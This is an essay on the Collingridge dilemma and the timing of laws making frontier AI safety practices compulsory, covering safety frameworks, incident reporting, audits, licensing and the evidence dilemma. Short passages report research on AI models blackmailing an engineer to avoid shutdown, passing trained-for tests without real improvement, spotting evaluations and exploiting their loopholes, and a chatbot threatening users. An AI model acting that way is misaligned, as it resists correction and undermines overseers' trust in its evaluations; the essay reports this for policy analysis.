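# The Collingridge dilemma and when to turn voluntary AI safety practice into law

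## What the Collingridge dilemma is

A few companies build the most capable AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities, report some of the results and guard the models against theft, mostly under policies they wrote themselves. Legislators must choose when, if ever, to make these practices compulsory. Their choice is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, a general problem in controlling technology. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it takes a great deal of time and money.

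### An information problem and a power problem

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early stages, nobody knows enough about the social consequences to justify controls, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

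Collingridge's example was the motor car, as retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but changing the car means changing much else as well, because fuel supply, roads and the layout of towns have developed around it.

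The first half of the dilemma is an information problem, because when rules are easiest to make, too little is known to make them well. Research reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, since some effects don't exist until millions of people use the technology and change their habits around it. The second half is a power problem. It comes partly from entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to change because other things have adapted to it, and partly from politics, since companies, workers and customers who depend on the technology will defend it. A government can ease one problem without easing the other. Legislators can learn more about a model's dangers from better testing and still lack the votes to pass a law, while a regulator with ample legal powers may still not know what to require.

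History does not support the conclusion of Croy's formal version of the dilemma, which is that control is either impossible or not feasible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, points out that industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up late, but with real effect. It argues that experience refutes only the most extreme form of the dilemma, and that the tension between knowledge and control is severe for some technologies and mild for others. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, which fits general-purpose AI rather well. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge himself did not think the problem hopeless. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are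 easy to correct.

Writers on AI policy have restated the dilemma with a change that matters for legislation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's version the thing that hardens is the technology. Here the rule can harden too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains why: every change to a statute means a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of forces from the one that passed the original. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would bind.)

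The pacing problem is the related claim that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as a separate difficulty that compounds the dilemma. This distinction is sound, because even a legislature that could pass laws quickly would not know which ones to pass in a technology's early years.

### What the companies have promised

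AI companies made their main voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to test new models for security risks, protect unreleased models from theft and publish reports on what their models can do (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). A second round of commitments followed in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks, say which risks they would consider intolerable and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*).

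These promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the signatories defined it as models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, and sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute on the ground that the boundary moves.

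Where the July 2023 commitments, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies passed that mark long ago. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with the most advanced model of the company making the promise, so a weaker company's next model could be covered while still trailing the leaders. Such differences do little damage in a voluntary text, but in a statute they determine who has to comply.

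A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. The company usually starts by listing the risks it worries about, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. It then defines the capability levels that would make each risk serious, tests its models against them, and sets out the safeguards required at each level. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must add security measures, limits on use and live monitoring.

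The companies' frameworks vary considerably. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta would withhold a model that reaches its "high" risk level and stop development at "critical"; OpenAI would allow a "high" model with safeguards and halt development at "critical" until stronger ones exist; xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Several also applied stricter safeguards that year as a precaution, because they could not rule out through testing that a new model had reached a risk threshold or soon would. This is some evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do, but weaker evidence that they affect it enough, since outside checks on compliance remain rare and most frameworks contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

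### Promises, policies and legal duties

A promise, a published policy and a legal duty can use the same wording but differ in who can change them and what happens after a breach. A promise binds a company mainly through its reputation. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

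A published policy is more exact, so outsiders can compare what the company does with what it wrote. The company can still revise the text whenever it likes. Karnofsky counts this as an advantage while knowledge is limited. Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory, OpenAI labeled its own "Beta", and both could correct mistakes without anyone's permission. The same freedom lets a company loosen a rule when it becomes a burden. Wildeford describes the pressure to do so as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would gain if all were careful, but each gains more by being careless while its rivals stay careful.

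A public authority can compel a company to fulfill a legal duty or punish it for failing to, and the company cannot release itself from that duty. The line between legal duties and voluntary commitments is somewhat blurred, at least in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that breaks a public commitment could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, for deceiving the public. Wildeford adds that courts may also consider common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a voluntary practice that spreads widely enough can acquire some legal force before any legislature votes on it.

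The companies expected law to follow. According to both White House texts, the signatories intend their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed them and said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Few of those involved disputed that some law would come, but they left open which practices it should cover, and when.

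### Six rungs of hardening

Hardening means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. A legislature has at least six such duties to choose from, though people often argue about hardening as a single step from self-regulation to regulation. The duties can be ranked roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What legislators need to settle first |
|---|---|---|
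| 1. Publish a framework | Write a safety framework and make it public | Which developers to cover |
| 2. Keep to it | Follow its own published framework | How to recognise a breach |
| 3. Report incidents | Tell an authority about serious failures and misuse | What counts as an incident |
| 4. Submit to audit | Let outsiders check its tests and safeguards | What auditors should examine, and who may be one |
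| 5. Obey corrective orders | Fix, restrict or withdraw a model on an authority's instruction | What degree of danger justifies an order |
| 6. Obtain a licence | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | How safe a model has to be |

The right-hand column gets harder to fill in further down the table, so whether it is too early or too late to act can differ from rung to rung.

Lawmakers need little foresight to impose a duty to publish, because the developer supplies the content and can improve it as the science improves. They have begun with this kind of duty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the European Union's AI Act has safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety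 frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Complications begin at the second rung, a duty to keep to the framework. A company legally bound by its own framework has a reason to write a vaguer one, so this duty may make frameworks less candid and therefore less worth reading.

Waiting for better information before requiring incident reports is self-defeating, because the reports provide that information. If no one has to record near misses in a given year, they cannot be collected later. Governments have still been slow to set up incident reporting. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

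The objection that legislation is premature is stronger for audits, because an audit needs a standard and competent people to apply it. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, one on designating independent verification bodies and one creating a register of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was building its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. In effect, the legislature conceded part of the objection by not requiring the register until January 2029.

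An authority needs to understand a danger when it issues a corrective order, which may be years after the legislature created the power to do so. Not understanding the danger today is therefore a poor reason to withhold that power. Delay could also be harmful, because a government that starts drafting a statute only after finding a dangerous model in wide use faces exactly the power problem. Karnofsky points out, however, that giving an agency power to make rules is itself hard to reverse, because it gives discretion to particular people, and removing them may take another political fight.

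Of the duties on the scale, licensing requires legislators to know the most. Karnofsky compares AI with two industries in which regulators decide what is safe enough. Nuclear regulators estimate the probabilities of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, and American drug regulators require studies of a drug's effects on health measures chosen in advance. For AI-assisted weapons making, he wrote in late 2024, there were no past cases to study and no statistics from which to estimate how often it would happen. Legislators who wrote a licensing law without such evidence would have to guess at the standard or leave it to an agency. But licensing is also the only duty that requires official approval before a model is released, which matters if the harm cannot be undone. Developers are likely to resist it more with each year of investment.

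So someone can consistently believe that mandatory incident reporting is overdue and that licensing would be premature. With each measure, legislators can act too early or too late. If they act too early, they may pass a rule that misses the real danger or burdens harmless work, and that rule may be as hard to remove as the technology it was meant to govern. If they wait too long, they may lose the power to make any rule, because too many people have come to depend on the status quo or because the harm has already happened.

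## Collingridge's own answer: correctable decisions

Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. He did not conclude that governments must control technologies early. He had in mind projects such as power stations and housing programmes, but his advice applies to laws as well.

### Deciding under ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ignorance. Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the option with the best expected result. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the outcomes. Collingridge held that anyone who develops or regulates a new technology decides under ignorance. He therefore expected little from Bayesian decision theory, which relies on probabilities, as Croy explains.

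This view came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot prove a theory true but can expose a false one. Collingridge thought the same way about decisions. According to Genus and Stirling, he was criticizing the "justificationist" model, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. He thought that nobody could meet that standard and that the pressure to meet it leads people to hide their doubts. A sensible decision-maker instead keeps looking for signs of error after the decision, which Collingridge called monitoring, and stays able to act on them. Horner makes a similar case in computer ethics, where people trying to prevent unforeseen effects face the same ignorance.

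Later writers call this approach intelligent trial and error. People take small steps, spread the power to decide, keep designs flexible and try to learn fast while little is at stake. The method depends on errors showing up in time. Lung cancer from asbestos typically appears twenty years or more after exposure, and many small steps can add up to a very large commitment in that time.

### What makes a mistake cheap

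Corrigibility is Collingridge's word for ease of correction. A decision is highly corrigible if people could discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and if the damage would be small and easy to repair. A decision can do well on discovery and badly on repair, or the reverse.

Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody knows this cost in advance, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the project has to stop. His use of the term is not entirely consistent, and in a passage that Croy quotes, "high control costs" seems to mean the cost of gaining flexibility. A choice is insensitive to error when people can find and fix a mistake soon, and when choosing wrongly makes little difference to the final result. Keeping options open means having other technologies or designs to turn to, which Collingridge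 regarded as another way of describing corrigibility.

Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity capacity. It can order one large power station for $1,000 million, or build twenty small ones in sequence for $60 million each. If demand grows as forecast, the small stations cost $1,200 million, and the region has paid an extra $200 million for flexibility it did not need. If demand reaches only half the forecast, the region stops after ten stations and has spent $600 million instead of $1,000 million. If these are the only two possibilities, the small stations are cheaper on average whenever the chance of low demand is above one in three.

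Real planners may never find out that their forecast was wrong. Because they fear blackouts more than spare capacity, they tend to assume high growth in demand and order large power stations to match. Electricity becomes plentiful, consumers use more of it, and the growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It makes another large station look safe and energy efficiency look risky, because the planners count only a failure to meet the forecast demand as an error.

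### The warning signs of inflexibility

Collingridge named four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A long lead time delays the discovery of mistakes. Large units make each mistake bigger, and heavy investment gives the owners a reason to continue despite mistakes. Special infrastructure has little value for anything else, so abandoning the technology means writing that off too. Such technologies may well still be cheaper than more correctable ones when everything goes to plan.

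He applied the signs to several cases, including nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Manufacturers designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting for operating experience with smaller ones. British councils put up tower blocks from factory-made panels, and in 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a new block in east London. Many families already lived in similar buildings, and councils had to strengthen or demolish their homes to correct the mistake. The United States had planned to launch most of its satellites on the shuttle, so it was short of other rockets when NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months after *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

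Nuclear power is an awkward example for Collingridge. He thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management. The article puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero. For Chernobyl it gives about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected later ones, fewer than American coal power caused in a single year. It attributes this record to the several layers of protection that engineers could build in and to the small number of competent organisations that ran the plants. An inflexible technology can therefore be fairly safe if its operators take enough precautions in advance. The safety record does not answer Collingridge's economic point, because even a safe reactor wastes money if nobody needs the electricity.

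### Why organisations carry on with mistakes

Even when an error is cheap to fix, it won't be fixed if nobody will admit it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge blamed this reluctance partly on competition between companies, countries or regional blocs. Once competitors all picture the future in terms of one technology, they try to perfect it faster than their rivals and stop exploring alternatives. The usual complaint is that competition makes AI companies careless, but even careful companies may have fewer options left if they have all committed to the same technology.

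The other obstacle is expert dogmatism. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and that they serve the large organisations that commission their work. Secrecy protects their claims from criticism, and a few people can dominate a field. In his example, the findings of one leading authority, Kehoe, determined the accepted limit for safe lead exposure in the 1930s, and the limit was wrong. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, so long as they kept to scientific standards and their opponents had the means to answer them.

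This matters for safety frameworks because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that sells it. Collingridge's account suggests that a single official verdict on a model's safety would be a poor substitute for giving several groups of outside experts, with different sponsors, access to the model.

### Frontier AI under the same test

The warning signs are mixed for frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that AI systems are software, which people can copy and scale without limit, and that they improve rapidly. This ease of copying makes a model easy to correct if a company runs it on its own computers, because the company can alter or withdraw it for all its customers at once. The control cost is then low. If the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the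 model work, the same ease of copying makes correction nearly impossible, because anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot recall it.

AI hardware looks more like Collingridge's own cases than the software does. Frontier models need large data centres, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which companies have to order based on forecasts. A hedging circle could develop here too. Plentiful computing power would encourage customers to build AI into their work, and their demand would then seem to justify the next data centre.

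Customers can also become inflexible without owning any hardware. Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can meet the criteria for an inflexible technology. Replacing a program may be simple, but it is harder once an organisation has arranged its work around it.

Mistakes may be harder to find than to fix, since developers' tests cannot always rule out dangerous abilities. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that an AI system's performance or behaviour may change abruptly and the effects may spread quickly to connected systems. Being able to withdraw a model within an hour helps little if the serious harm has already happened.

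AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" in a different sense from Collingridge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it means an AI system's property of accepting correction and shutdown, whereas Collingridge used the term to describe a human decision. The meanings are connected, since a system that resisted shutdown would greatly raise the control cost of the decision to deploy it. But even a fully obedient system could become entrenched. The same paper describes how a more capable system might gradually displace human institutions simply by performing better on more and more problems.

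### A statute is also a commitment

Legislators who want to keep a technology correctable may do so with a law that is itself hard to correct. The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) writes of the "near-permanence of regulation". The American Academy of Actuaries describes a traditional principle of rulemaking under which regulators should never need to change a rule once they have published it. That principle is the justificationist model in legal form. Collingridge's warning signs carry over to statutes fairly well:

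| Warning sign | In a power station | In a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Years of planning and construction | Years of drafting, rulemaking and court cases before anyone sees the effects |
| Large units | One very large plant | One comprehensive act that legislators must reopen as a whole |
| High capital costs | Money already spent on the plant | Money that companies have already spent on compliance |
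| Special infrastructure | Fuel supply and waste storage | Agencies, auditors and technical standards that exist because of the act |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a law they once opposed, because it now burdens new competitors. Auditors have an interest in keeping audits compulsory.

A narrow duty is easier to correct than a broad one, but legislators also need to ask whether they would notice if it failed. Anyone who reads a company's published safety framework can see if it is empty, but if a licensing office wrongly refuses a safe model, people never get its benefits, and the mistake may go undetected for years.

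Two recent works on AI and complexity theory recommend something close to Collingridge's remedy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) proposes treating new regulation as provisional and giving institutions authority to adapt the rules to what they observe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* sees advantages in open-ended standards, which leave regulators free to respond, but adds that regulators must then keep their information about AI systems up to date. Such discretion makes badly drafted details easier to correct. It is less help in reversing the decision to create the regulator, which, as Karnofsky warned, may be hard to undo. Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, which forces a review but does not guarantee a good one.

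Declining to legislate needs the same scrutiny, because entrenchment continues while the legislature waits. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options", so waiting may not be the most flexible choice, even though the legislature can always pass a law next year.

### Objections to the remedy

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In the power station example, the region needed to know whether the chance of low demand was above one in three. Collingridge said that people cannot make such predictions early on, so he seems to have ruled out the information his own advice requires. He anticipated this objection, arguing that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, without predicting what will happen to it. Judging it this way may identify the more flexible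 option, but it cannot show that the option is worth its price. Croy also points out that urgent goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach. He proposes a weaker rule, that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue. His rule is easier to defend, and it suits AI policy, where people know something about the risks but not enough to calculate them.

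Other critics said Collingridge treated technology and society as separate, with society trying to steer technology from outside. He answered in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". This is a fair defence of his explanations, which are full of companies, experts and governments. It is a less convincing defence of his remedy, which he sometimes explained by imagining a single controller who adjusts a system in response to signals.

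Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, develop this criticism. They doubt that the dilemma's three assumptions, about time, knowledge and the power of particular actors, still hold. Much modern research has practical purposes from the start, so people can debate those purposes before anyone can predict the consequences. This approach suits frontier AI, whose developers openly intend to match or exceed human intellectual abilities. Liebert and Schmidt also complain that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Legislators therefore cannot tell from his book which stage AI has reached. Liebert and Schmidt add that strict use of his criteria could stop new technologies altogether.

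Collingridge also left open who should take part in decisions. He wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling note that he did not say how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could gain influence over much stronger interests. Vetoes can prevent bad decisions, but they can also make it harder to correct those already made, because any one group can block the change.

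Genus and Stirling nevertheless think Collingridge deserves closer attention. They reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement that asks researchers and funders to anticipate the social effects of their work, and found that writers in the field often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Some discuss corrigibility, but few take up the hedging circle, expert dogmatism or the problems of scale. Genus and Stirling base this on a critical reading, not a systematic count, but it helps explain how a book about correcting mistakes came to be known as a case for early control.

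### Did Collingridge argue for preemptive control?

Thierer's essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as largely a restatement of the pacing problem, with "an implicit solution" of controlling technologies preemptively, while they are young. Thierer connects this solution to the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should restrict innovations until their developers prove them harmless. The American Academy of Actuaries is more sympathetic to the principle, calling it "a suitable antidote" to the dilemma.

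Collingridge's text does not support this reading. A regulator who required developers to prove a new technology harmless would be asking for a full justification in advance, and developers would need foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Liebert and Schmidt say that Collingridge criticises the dilemma and then offers ways to keep a technology controllable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* also reads him as favouring governance that is proactive but adapts to new evidence.

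Thierer is partly right, because Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, even before anyone has shown harm. This rule amounts to refusing any technology that comes only in large, irreversible steps, but for most technologies it affects their form, for example by favouring small units over large ones. Thierer's description fits some of the people who cite Collingridge, such as those who want to regulate AI "early and often", better than it fits Collingridge.

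The two men also have more in common than the essay suggests. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer argues that people cope with major changes through constant trial and error, and learn from the results. Collingridge also relied on trial and error, but he did not assume that people could always withstand the errors, so he wanted them to check this before committing themselves.

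## The information problem: the risk of legislating too early

To write a good safety law early, legislators need to know which risks are serious, which controls reduce them, and which companies or models the law should cover. Research can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, a legislature may be sure that AI helps criminals break into computers but not know which test would show that a model is safe. A duty to publish a safety framework depends mainly on knowing which companies or models to cover, whereas a licensing law requires all three answers.

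### Which risks are serious

Opinions about risk rest partly on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and many recent forecasts were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected less. Models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate, while the heads of AI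 companies were only slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and fairly close on several other tests, except Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters for safety law because cyberattacks are among the dangers that companies' safety frameworks are meant to control. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their own unusually fast scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

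However, a model can improve very quickly without changing the world at the same speed. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The evidence of harm is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups have used AI in real cyber operations. They describe AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common these are. For biological weapons, the main evidence is still that companies' tests could not rule out that models would give novices meaningful help.

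### Which controls reduce them

A control can look effective because developers have trained the model to pass the test for it. In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave. With about 10,000 examples, the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent.

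This success was narrower than it looked, because training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations they wrote, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This training matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

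Suppose a legislature in 2025 had required a rate below 2 per cent on the original test before a model could be released. A company could have met it with the narrow training and sold a model that was hardly safer in other situations. The regulator would also have lost a useful warning sign, because passing a test reveals less about a model's other faults when the model was trained to pass it.

Training towards a test does not always fail in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, using public safety benchmarks as targets. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not targeted, in separate audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A required test is therefore more informative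 if someone checks the result with tests the developer did not train for. A statute can allow for this by letting a regulator choose the tests. Even then, the regulator may miss something. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Whom the rule should cover

Drafters of AI laws need an easily measured sign that a model belongs to the frontier. They have usually chosen the computing power or the money used to train it, and SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, used both. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) objected that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing-power thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order of the time.

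Since then the measure has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training, when developers refine it for particular tasks or let it use more computing power while answering. Two models with equally large initial training runs can therefore differ considerably in what they can do. Larger training runs still produce better models, so the measure still has some use.

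The harm from a law covering too many models or too few depends on the duty it imposes. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend cost and compute thresholds for light duties, such as registering a model with the government, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They say less about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Missing such a model does no more harm than having no law, unless officials take its absence from the register as a sign that it is safe.

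### The Audio Home Recording Act: a rule for the wrong machine

The United States made a coverage mistake of this kind with home music recording. Cassettes lost quality each time a copy was copied, but digital recorders could make copies of copies with no loss. Record companies feared losing sales, and manufacturers feared lawsuits. Congress settled the matter in 1992, before many households owned a digital recorder. *RIAA v Diamond Multimedia Systems* (Webb, 2000) describes the result as a compromise.

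The long title of the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, as reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization, lists the three parts of the bargain. Manufacturers had to equip every digital audio recorder with a Serial Copy Management System, which let the owner copy an original recording but not copy that copy. They also had to pay a royalty on recorders and blank media, which the Copyright Office collected for the music industry. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue over the sale of these recorders or over consumers' noncommercial copying with them.

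Few consumers bought the machines the Act covered, so the royalties were disappointing. By 1995 industry executives had declared one of the new formats, the digital compact cassette, a failure, and its rival, the MiniDisc, was doing poorly. People instead copied music as MP3s on personal computers, which the Act did not cover because recording music was not their main purpose.

In 1998 record companies and artists sued Diamond Multimedia, the maker of the Rio, a portable player that took MP3 files from a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court ruled in June 1999 that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, so Diamond owed no royalty and did not have to install the copy controls. The Act did not cover music that passed through a computer, and the judges thought Congress had intended this.

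*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses the Act as a warning against anticipatory regulation, saying that the arrival of the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. This is nearly right, but personal computers were already common in 1992, and Congress knew enough about them to leave them out. Legislators failed to foresee that people would use them to record music. A broader definition might have lasted longer, but it would have put copy controls and royalties on every computer, and the computer industry would have fought it. The Act suffered from both poor foresight and ordinary bargaining between industries, and waiting a few years would have fixed only the poor foresight.

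The Act is still in force, and the damage was modest. Manufacturers built copy controls into machines that few people wanted, and the record companies put their political effort into the wrong device. A statute that identifies frontier AI models by how companies trained them in the year it passed would have much the same drafting problem, and it could do more harm if it missed a dangerous model.

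### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the survey that Bengio chairs, gave the information problem the name AI policymakers now use, the "evidence dilemma". It warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI abilities improved suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes this passage in laying the groundwork for state policy.

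The sudden leap is an addition to Collingridge's argument. In his cases, people act too late because roads, factories and habits have grown up around a technology over many years. With a sudden leap, a government could be too late within months, before anyone depended on the new system.

In the 2026 edition, the danger of acting early is entrenchment, not just wasted effort, as before. The executive summary also no longer says that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk. Both changes make early legislation look slightly less attractive, but they are a weak basis for arguing against it, since the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

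The first edition also mentioned two approaches that companies and governments were developing to ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers particular safeguards, and in the other, a developer has to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. While the evidence is unclear, a company can go ahead under the first approach but has to wait under the second. Both depend on tests that people can trust, so models' growing ability to recognise tests weakens both.

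### How much evidence should a law need?

Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors published their statement on 24 September 2024, while the governor of California was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. They mainly argue that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because a major law based on a poor understanding may do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint matching possible future conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on what to do if it appeared.

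Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could have learned from. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because an opponent could later use the documents in court.

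The available evidence is biased in ways that more research of the same kind will not correct. Crude prejudice in a chatbot's answers is easier to study than subtle prejudice, and familiar failures are easier to study than unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew. Researchers' financial ties to industry are another source of bias. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them.

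Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a national AI institute.

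Much of this is compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues wrote. They too favoured incident reporting, said transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and suggested a registry of capable models. In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others went further, urging policymakers to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

The 2024 statement defines neither "highly committal" nor "high", so a legislator could cite it against a licensing law, as its authors presumably intended, or against almost any law. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted at the time that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" were also critics of SB 1047, and that they were implying that catastrophic risks should be left alone until more was known. The demand for evidence of marginal risk is also hard to meet in advance. Karnofsky points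 out that well-grounded answers about AI and weapons may not be available until models that clearly pose the danger exist. A rule that permits action only then accepts the risk of legislating too late in order to avoid legislating too early.

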